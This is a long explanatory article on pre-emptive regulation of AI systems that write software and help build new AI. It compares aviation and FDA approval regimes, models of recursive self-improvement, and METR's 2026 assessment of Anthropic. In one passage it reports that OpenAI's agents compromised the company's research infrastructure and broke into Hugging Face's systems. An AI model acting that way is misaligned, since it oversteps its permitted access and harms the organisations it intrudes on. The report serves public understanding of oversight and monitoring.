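# Pre-emptive regulation of automated machine learning and AI systems that write software

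## What is regulated, and when a rule counts as pre-emptive

Pre-emptive regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means rules that apply before a developer trains, uses or releases a system. The alternative is liability, under which the developer acts as it sees fit and pays if someone comes to harm. In 2025 and 2026, some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies argued for pre-emptive rules on systems that write software and systems that help to build new AI. American lawyers use "preemption" in a different sense, for a federal law overriding state laws.

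The proposals cover several kinds of automation, and people often use the names for them loosely. Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that runs many trials to find a good model design, settings or training recipe, instead of having a human engineer do it. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human input. Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) is the use of AI systems to do the work of creating new AI systems, and it can use both AutoML and coding agents.

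### AutoML: a search, step by step

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which training tunes on examples until the network gives good answers. Before training starts, an engineer has to set things such as the number of layers, their size and how fast the weights may change. Engineers long chose these settings by experience and trial and error. AutoML uses a program to do the trial and error. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), a survey of automatic network design, traces the idea back to at least the late 1980s.

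The program searches a permitted set of designs for the design *a* with the lowest value of L_val(w\*(a), a). The term w\*(a) is the set of weights that design *a* has after training on one part of the data, and L_val is the trained network's error on another part, not used in training. Training the weights is therefore a loop inside the search for a design.

Wide interest came only with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), from Google. Zoph and Le wanted a network that could sort CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, into its ten classes. A small network, the controller, wrote the specifications of other networks one layer at a time. For each layer it picked 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters (small windows of weights that slide across the image) and a filter height and width, each 1, 3, 5 or 7. That makes 64 possible layers, so even the six-layer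 networks the search began with had about 69 billion possible versions, too many to try.

A graphics chip then trained each design for 50 passes through 45,000 images. The program measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 held-back images and gave the controller a reward based on the result. If the reward was above the running average of earlier ones, the controller became more likely to repeat the choices behind it, and if it was below, less likely. Then the controller wrote more designs. Zoph and Le ran 800 of these trials at a time on 800 chips and allowed deeper networks as the search went on.

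After 12,800 trials, the researchers took the design with the best score, tuned a few settings in a smaller search, trained it in full and tested it on new images. It got 3.65% of them wrong. The closest comparable human design got 3.74% wrong and ran slightly slower, while the best human design in the comparison got 3.46% wrong. A follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), took 20,000 trials on 450 chips. According to White and colleagues, later methods need much less computing because similar designs share weights, so the program doesn't have to train each one from scratch.

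In these experiments, people wrote the list of filter sizes, supplied the photographs and chose accuracy as the score. The controller could pick only from that list.

### Coding agents and automated AI R&D

A coding agent can write any program, run it, read the error message and try again, rather than choosing from such a menu. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's short exchanges with the work of an agent, which may run alone for minutes or hours and use other software. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer pointed Claude at the problem with very little instruction, and Claude tested one setting after another until it had isolated an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours,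 and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

In ordinary use, people still direct the work of coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

An agent that writes AI software is doing AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide this research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They count any use of AI in any stage as automation, from a system that only suggests hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that does everything. A rule about automation in this sense therefore has to specify the degree of automation it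 covers.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a better way to train a small language model. The agent writes a script that tries 200 combinations of settings, runs the trials on the company's machines, repairs two that crash, compares the scores and copies the best settings into the code for the next, larger model. The search is AutoML, and the software that wrote and launched it is a coding agent. The whole job is automated AI R&D because it produces a better method for training AI. A regulator who wanted to cover only one of the three would have trouble defining where it begins.

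Anthropic runs something close to this as a test of every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, so it rewrites the code, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Anthropic's model made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, a newer model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be taken as a speed-up of real training runs, so the comparison with a skilled person is more informative.

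In a less tightly specified experiment, also from April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap between a poor result and the ideal one they could close. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

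The most common term for all this is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI systems build better successors, which then build better ones. Companies disagree on where it starts. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that this has not happened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, applies it to the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, which was already under way that year. A statute that banned "recursive self-improvement" without defining it might outlaw much of the laboratories' daily work, or might cover nothing that yet exists. "Full" RSI is a safer term when no human takes part.

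### Four points in the life of a model

These rules mostly target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A company gathers data and computing power, trains the model, lets its own staff use it, and then releases it to customers. Someone may be harmed at some stage.

A rule can apply at four points on this line. Before training, a public authority can require a licence to start. Before internal use, it can require a risk assessment or impose a waiting period during which the company may not use the new model to make future models more capable. Before release, it can require tests or an official clearance. After harm, courts can award damages and regulators can levy fines. Only the rules at the first three points are pre-emptive, although the prospect of damages or fines also influences developers in advance.

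Internal use means that a developer runs its own model inside the company, including for research, before any release or without one. Most products have little effect before they are sold, but a developer can use a model that is good at programming immediately, and is that model's most valuable customer. Anthropic told investors in its share offering documents that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

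Laboratories usually use a model internally before they sell it. Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said the gap is weeks or sometimes a couple of months, according to Rediff. He added that the internal models may be the most dangerous because they are the most capable. If a model finishes training in January and goes on sale in March, the laboratory could use it for two months to write code and prepare training data for its successor. A test just before release may then find a serious flaw, but withholding the model from the public would not undo the work it had already done.

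Harm can also come before a model is released, too early for a rule that applies only at release to prevent it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. The models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

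There are still reasons to be cautious about regulating internal use. It lets developers find faults before they release a model to the public, and it is easier to monitor than use by millions of strangers. Anthropic reports that an automatic monitor checks every action of the agents on its main platform before it takes effect, and that in August it blocked about one action in 47,000. Outsiders have little to compare these figures with, because a model in internal use is not on the market for them to examine. A rule at this stage would also have to govern a private firm's everyday work.

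### How much of the work AI did by late 2026

The laboratories supply most of the figures on their own automation, and these do not all measure the same thing. Anthropic calculated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that went into its code base as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its share-offering filing gives Claude's share of "contributions" in September as more than 90%. The filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, so the two figures do not establish a rise from 80% to 90%. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting a high share, because the filing is meant to sell its stock and the company sells coding agents.

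Writing code is only part of research. For the rest, Anthropic published an index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The research group Epoch AI devised the scale, which has one higher level, where no human takes part. Anthropic found no area of its research that had reached that level.

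OpenAI measures how often agents finish tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share completed without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that consisted of monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that consisted of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

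These systems are weakest at choosing what to do. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, the researchers responsible for the first and largest stage of training credited every core idea to people. By GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic tested the same ability by asking its models for a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models did better only about a fifth of the time.

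Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that progress of this sort amounts to a self-improving machine. He notes that models have gained most where a computer can check the answer, as with code. He also cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the research, persisting with approaches that had plainly failed. This result fits OpenAI's spread of success rates rather well, but it is weaker as a forecast, given how much several of the measures above changed within six months.

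### From Good's argument to the bills of 2026

The underlying worry dates to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpassed any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

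The first step in Good's argument is hard to dispute, because a machine better than everyone at everything is better at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion also requires that improvements not become harder so quickly that progress slows to a crawl, and the definition of the machine does not guarantee this. Good expected the all-surpassing machine to come before the loop in which machines improve machines, but the laboratories of 2026 began to close that loop with systems that were excellent at programming and mediocre at choosing research questions. If the loop matters, the time for a rule comes earlier than one would expect from Good's argument.

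Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), with the idea of a "seed AI" that would start the process. Mostly specialists used the term until Anthropic's June 2026 report, after which it "erupted on social media", in the words of *RSI Is the New AGI*. In September an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI also favoured a slower pace but argued that the companies could manage it themselves, while OpenAI said the law should require laboratories to track and publish signs of RSI. In November METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that progress at Anthropic had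 roughly doubled in speed, and Amodei proposed a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a frontier model may help build a more capable one. By then legislators had drafted bills to restrict AI that builds AI, and most of these remain proposals.

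## Pre-approval of code generators and self-updating models in aviation and medicine

Aviation authorities already give advance approval to some programs that write aircraft software, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for some medical AI that its maker plans to retrain after sale. In both industries the law requires checks on every product, and repeating all of them for each generated file or retrained model would be slow.

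### When a tool that writes flight code needs approval

Makers of aircraft software mostly follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA, which its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It grades software by the harm a failure could do, from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to level D, where the effects are minor. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check the software.

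DO-178C is not law. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in full. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching text.

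According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, a company that uses an automated tool to meet a DO-178C objective must either verify the tool's output or qualify the tool. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence for the certifying authority that the tool does its job reliably.

How much evidence it needs depends partly on what a faulty tool could do. DO-178C has three criteria for this, and LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing*, from another tool vendor, gives their wording:

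- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the flight software, so a fault in the tool could put an error into the aircraft.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that checks software, where the company also uses the result to justify dropping some other check or development step.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that only checks, and could at worst miss an error.

A program that tests whether source code follows the company's style rules falls under criterion 3. A program that proves a calculation can never overflow falls under criterion 2 if the company then skips some of its tests with extreme inputs. In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several layers of checking. Skipping those tests removes one of them.

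The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes flight code (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks, and replaces other checks (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

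At TQL-5 a company can qualify a tool itself, without any documents from the vendor, by showing that the tool meets the company's needs on the company's own machines. At TQL-4 someone must also describe every function in the tool and verify that the tool matches the description. A code generator at the top levels takes about as much effort as the flight software itself, according to Pothon.

### A code generator for an elevator

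Suppose engineers draw a block diagram of the control law for an aircraft's elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down. The diagram multiplies the position of the pilot's stick by a constant, subtracts a correction for how fast the nose is already moving, and limits the result to 25 degrees either way. A code generator turns the diagram into source code for level A software, but it has an undetected fault that makes it leave out the limit in certain rare layouts.

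If the company checks the output, reviewers compare the generated code with the diagram line by line, and testers run the compiled program. Someone should notice that the limit is missing. The generator then needs no approval, but the company must repeat these checks whenever it changes the diagram and generates new code.

A company that wants to skip most of the source-code review must qualify the generator at TQL-1. The tool's developer writes down every rule the generator uses to turn a diagram into code, including the rule for limits, reviews those rules and tests that the generator follows them. Faults must be found at this stage, because nobody will review the code line by line later. The company must still measure the finished program's longest running time and memory use, and confirm that the generator processed every diagram.

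Qualifying a code generator is a large one-time expense, but it can avoid the recurring expense of checking the code each time it is regenerated. A company therefore has a reason to qualify the tool if it expects to regenerate the code fifty times, but probably not if it will do so only twice.

Neither route catches a mistake in the diagram. Pothon sums up the benefit of qualification as "What is in the model is in the code". If an engineer typed 35 degrees instead of 25, even a perfect generator would write 35.

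The approval also covers only one aircraft system. To use the generator on another, a company must show that the version, the requirements and the operating environment are unchanged and that the new job needs no stricter level of approval. If the generator changes, someone has to work out which tests to repeat, which is a burden for tools that change quickly. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that searches code for errors, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need a new qualification.

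### What aviation regulators say about AI

The criteria do not mention AI, but criterion 1 covers a coding agent that writes flight software, because its output could put an error into the aircraft. Nobody can write down the rules by which a language model turns a request into code, as the developer of the elevator generator did for that tool. In practice, a coding agent therefore cannot be qualified at TQL-1, and a company that uses one for level A software has to check everything the agent writes.

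EASA (2026) took much the same position in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA says an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes EASA's approach and is not binding. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists AI-based tools as a separate line of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. A draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying these tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026).

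EASA is further along with rules for AI in aviation systems themselves. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency's first formal proposal, from November 2025, covers models that learn from a fixed body of data and leaves generative AI, the kind that writes code, for a later extension. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet answered them and was planning a second proposal to adapt the general rules to each part of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

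The FAA has preferred to certify machine learning case by case. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports on an industry panel where Wes Ryan, who spent 20 years certifying new technology at the agency, said the FAA wants industry to "help teach the regulator through incremental certification". Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described the company's first machine-learning component to go through certification, which calculates the best cruising altitude. It gave pilots no new ability, and Collins chose it to test the approval process, which took more than a year of work with the FAA. Engineers train such a model on the ground, verify it and then freeze it, so the same input always gives the same output.

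Freezing the model makes it easier to certify but stops it improving. Another panellist, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation, hoped that makers might one day update a trained model without recertifying it, and said that regulators and industry had yet to define how. The FDA has already defined a way to do this for medical devices.

### Approving a medical model's future versions

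A maker generally needs new permission before it significantly changes a medical device, and retraining an AI model can be such a change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application. The FDA reviews them together with the device, and the maker can then make them without applying again. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance covers all three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance for devices much like one already on sale, De Novo review for new types of low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest.

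The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a device maker's plan describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess how they could affect the device's safety and effectiveness.

A plan can cover retraining a model to make it more accurate, or extending it to images from another make of scanner, but the device must keep its intended use. The FDA guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but a maker without an authorised plan still has the ordinary duty to apply.

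Suppose a company sells software that flags possible brain bleeds on hospital scans so that radiologists look at those patients first. The company plans to retrain the model twice a year on new scans and test each version on 2,000 scans not used in training, 400 with a bleed and 1,600 without. It may release a new version to hospitals only if that version finds at least 92% of the bleeds and wrongly flags at most 10% of the scans without one.

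In March the retrained model finds 376 of the 400 bleeds (94%) and wrongly flags 144 healthy scans (9%). The company installs it and records the result, without a new application. In September the next version finds 384 bleeds (96%), more than any earlier version, but wrongly flags 208 healthy scans (13%). The company has to keep the March version because the new one exceeds the limit on false alarms agreed with the FDA, which is there because false alarms push other urgent patients down the queue. The following year the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, and has to apply again because that is a new use.

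This arrangement would suit AutoML quite well, because a device maker could write the list of permitted designs and the score used to choose among them into its plan. But if a search tries thousands of designs against the same 2,000 scans, some will pass by luck, so the maker would have to test the chosen design on scans the search never used.

### Why a general coding agent does not fit

Both regimes approve a tool or model for one declared purpose. An aviation authority accepts a code generator for the elevator software on one aircraft, and the FDA accepts retraining for a program that detects bleeds. A coding agent, however, may write both web pages and training scripts for new AI models, and an authority that approved it for one of these jobs would learn little about the other.

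Making a coding agent repeatable is easier than showing that its code is correct. An agent given the same request twice may write two different programs, partly because the model generates text with some randomness and partly because the agent's output depends on the files and error messages it encounters. A company could reduce this variation by switching off the randomness and freezing the model, as Collins does, but it still would not know whether the code was right. The elevator generator has written rules that determine the correct code for any diagram, whereas a request in plain English has no such rules.

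Approval would also have trouble keeping up with new releases. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months apart, while Collins needed more than a year to get one altitude calculator approved. If every release needed a new qualification, companies would use either old models or unapproved ones.

The limits in the scan example are minimum standards, so a new version passes if it is good enough. People who want rules on AI that builds AI mostly worry that a new version will be too capable, or capable in ways its developer did not expect, and a minimum standard would not prevent that. A regulator would need to set a maximum level, or a measured level that triggers further review, for abilities that no earlier model had.

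Companies qualify code generators to avoid a review they would otherwise need, and they file change plans to avoid new applications. No regulator requires a line-by-line review from a laboratory whose agents write training code for its own use, so the laboratory would gain nothing from having the agents approved. Proposals to license whole AI models the way aircraft and drugs are licensed would create such a requirement. The precedents in this section can't replace it, because they are exceptions to requirements that already exist.

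### Checking the code instead

If nobody can qualify a coding agent, a regulator could instead require checks on what it produces. Aviation already allows a company to pair an unapproved generator with an approved checking program. The checker usually needs only TQL-5 or TQL-4 because it can miss an error but cannot add one. For level A software, that approval is much easier to get than TQL-1.

DO-330 comes with advice on pairing a code generator with a checker. As Pothon describes it, the company has to make sure that the checker covers everything that needs checking, that the generator can't interfere with it, and that one mistake can't affect both. Using separate teams or different technical methods helps prevent such shared mistakes. Two copies of one language model, one writing code and the other reviewing it, would be a poor pair by this standard because they are likely to miss the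 same errors.

A mathematical checker pairs better with a language model because the two work so differently. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) addresses the problem that language models don't guarantee correct code, which leaves AI-written code with no path to certification under standards such as DO-178C. In its system, a language model drafts a Java program, established engineering tools translate the draft into formal models and check them, and the results guide the next draft. The developer never has to read the formal models. Wei and Zhu call the resulting evidence a step toward certification, which is fair because the checking tools would need qualification too. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, so a wrong specification would get through, as the 35-degree limit did.

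DO-178C calls for companies to set coding rules and follow them, and a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, can find violations. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) used one to compare C++ code from five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, against MISRA C++, a set of rules for safety-critical software. Such a check takes little enough computing to run on everything an agent writes, but it won't detect a program that follows every rule and still does the wrong thing.

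That leaves flaws that only a person who understands the code's purpose is likely to notice, and there are probably many. OpenAI's agents had a 25% success rate on code for the systems that serve the company's models. Staff presumably caught many of the flaws, so the rate does not show how many got into working software, but it does show that there were many to catch.

Human reviewers have trouble keeping up with AI-generated code. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) cites research by Farrag in which AI coding tools raised productivity by 20 to 56% on well-defined tasks, while reviews took 91% longer. Kang concludes that a company that reviews everything at the traditional pace loses the entire benefit.

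If a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it, people spend five hours on the change. If an agent writes it in a few minutes and the review takes 91% longer, they spend about 1.9 hours. A faster agent would save almost no more time, because it would not shorten the review. Results in practice were worse. Kang also cites records from large groups of developers who submitted many more changes while their teams delivered no more than before. These figures describe older tools than the agents of late 2026, which write far more code per person, so the queue for review has probably grown.

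Kang proposes that banks match the review to the risk. When an agent changes the rules for approving loans, a person must approve the approach before the agent writes anything and authorise the result afterwards. For a change to the bank's mobile app, the agent writes and tests the code alone and a person approves its release. For internal tools, the whole process runs automatically, with monitoring afterwards. Kang estimates that this would keep 84 to 97% of the speed of unreviewed agents, but the estimate comes from a model of the process, and no bank has measured it.

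The scheme sorts code by how close it is to customers and how easily the bank can undo a mistake. That suits a bank but would work badly in an AI laboratory, where the script that trains the next model would get the lightest review because it is internal, touches no customer and is easy to replace. A regulator who wanted to check the output of AI that builds AI would have to put that script in the top category, and would then face the shortage of reviewers in the area where agents do the most work.

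## Why some want limits before harm appears

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter gave few reasons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the case in a report the next month and found good evidence that AI companies were automating their research quickly. The arguments that this would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down was the right answer, were mostly qualitative, but IFP could not rule them out.

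Step by step, the case for early limits is as follows:

1. AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces new AI.
2. Better AI may therefore make AI improve faster.
3. Faster progress leaves less time to build defences, weakens human oversight and concentrates power.
4. Some of the harm that could follow is permanent.
5. Rules that start after the harm are therefore too late.

The laboratories' own figures support the claim that the share is growing, at least for work whose result a computer can check. OpenAI also found that the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents finished alone rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. The other steps are much less settled.

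### A model of the feedback loop

Economists use a model of innovation to study how automation could lead to acceleration. Its main quantity, A, measures how efficiently a developer's methods turn computing into a capable AI model. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026 better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700, which means A doubled about every nine months.

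In the model, A grows at a rate proportional to

R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice the effort would make the software improve twice as fast, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes once researchers have found the easy ones.

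As long as people do the research, R rises only when a company hires more of them. With a fixed staff, progress slows. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Studies of AI software suggest the same pattern.

If AI does the research, better software means more or better artificial researchers on the same chips, so research effort R rises in proportion to the software level A. Substituting A for R gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the time to the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). Software progress therefore speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before (a multiplier of 0.93). If the two values are swapped,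 each doubling takes about 7% longer (a multiplier of 1.07).

The table starts from a first doubling of nine months and shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take.

| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 29% shorter | 2.5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 5.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 10.4 years |

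If the ratio were just above 1, the loop would speed up over years, and a regulator could watch it happen. At a ratio of 2.7, the eleventh doubling would take little more than a week. A regulator who knows only that the ratio is above 1 therefore knows rather little about how early a rule must come.

Progress can also jump without a runaway loop. If λ is 0.5 and agents suddenly multiply research effort by ten, software improves about three times as fast at first, then the pace declines. Tom Davidson, who has worked on these models for years, thinks full automation would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop, and writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that "we can't handle that."

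### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's strength in September 2026. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much coding agents help them, they estimated the gain at about 9%. Dividing 9 by 15 gives 0.6, which corresponds to λ/β and is well below 1.

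Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is rough, and they see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. Engineers may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a note for METR (2026), where both work, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A shortage of computing weakens the loop, because research needs chips for experiments as well as researchers, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips. If labour and chips matter equally, so that R is the square root of labour times chips, and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the artificial workforce raises R by only 41%. A λ of 0.6 then has the same effect as a λ of 0.3, the ratio in the table's middle row drops from 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling takes 15% more time than the last instead of 7% less.

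If labour could not replace chips at all, a thousand more agents would only lengthen the queue for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model implied that research labour can readily replace computing. Another, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, implied that the two are needed together. The difference matters because better software reduces the computing a small experiment needs, but a laboratory that has to test ideas at full scale still needs enough computing for a full-scale run.

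Cunningham and colleagues list other possible shortages besides computing: good data, and human judgement about which experiments are worth running. Any of these shortages could end an acceleration after a few doublings.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress has sped up comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined the company's research operation with access that outsiders rarely get. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computing and staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

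METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on a comparison of how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of the Epoch index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models, was 1.7.

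METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to tasks with a clear right answer.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The timing fits, since the slope changes around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. A hiring spree or a single research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not easily explain why it lasted. The evidence is still circumstantial, because there is no comparison case of Anthropic working without agents.

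Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates, saying in informal polls in October that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same amount. Reviews, experiments and meetings still take time.

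Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the danger. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

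Sceptics have focused on these gaps. One complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and others doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR has no legal right of access, so Anthropic could decline the next request.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputed the number. Mythos, one of Anthropic's recent models, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord calculated that the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence Anthropic had redacted, so readers cannot check whether he is right. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that almost every version of the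 analysis METR tried, with other statistical methods or without certain models, still gave a figure near 2.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, which could mean it was partly catching up. There is fairly good evidence that some acceleration took place, but its size is uncertain, and estimates of how much was due to AI rely mostly on evidence that isn't public.

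Even a confirmed doubling would not show that λ/β is above 1, because a large one-off increase in research effort could also produce it. Similarly, METR's findings convinced Davidson that full automation is closer than he had thought, but moved him only moderately towards expecting a runaway loop. The findings do count against the strictest view of computing as a bottleneck. On that view, faster growth in labour should hardly have mattered while computing grew at its old pace, yet progress roughly doubled. Shortages could still slow progress later. METR saw no sign of one that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times during the assessment.

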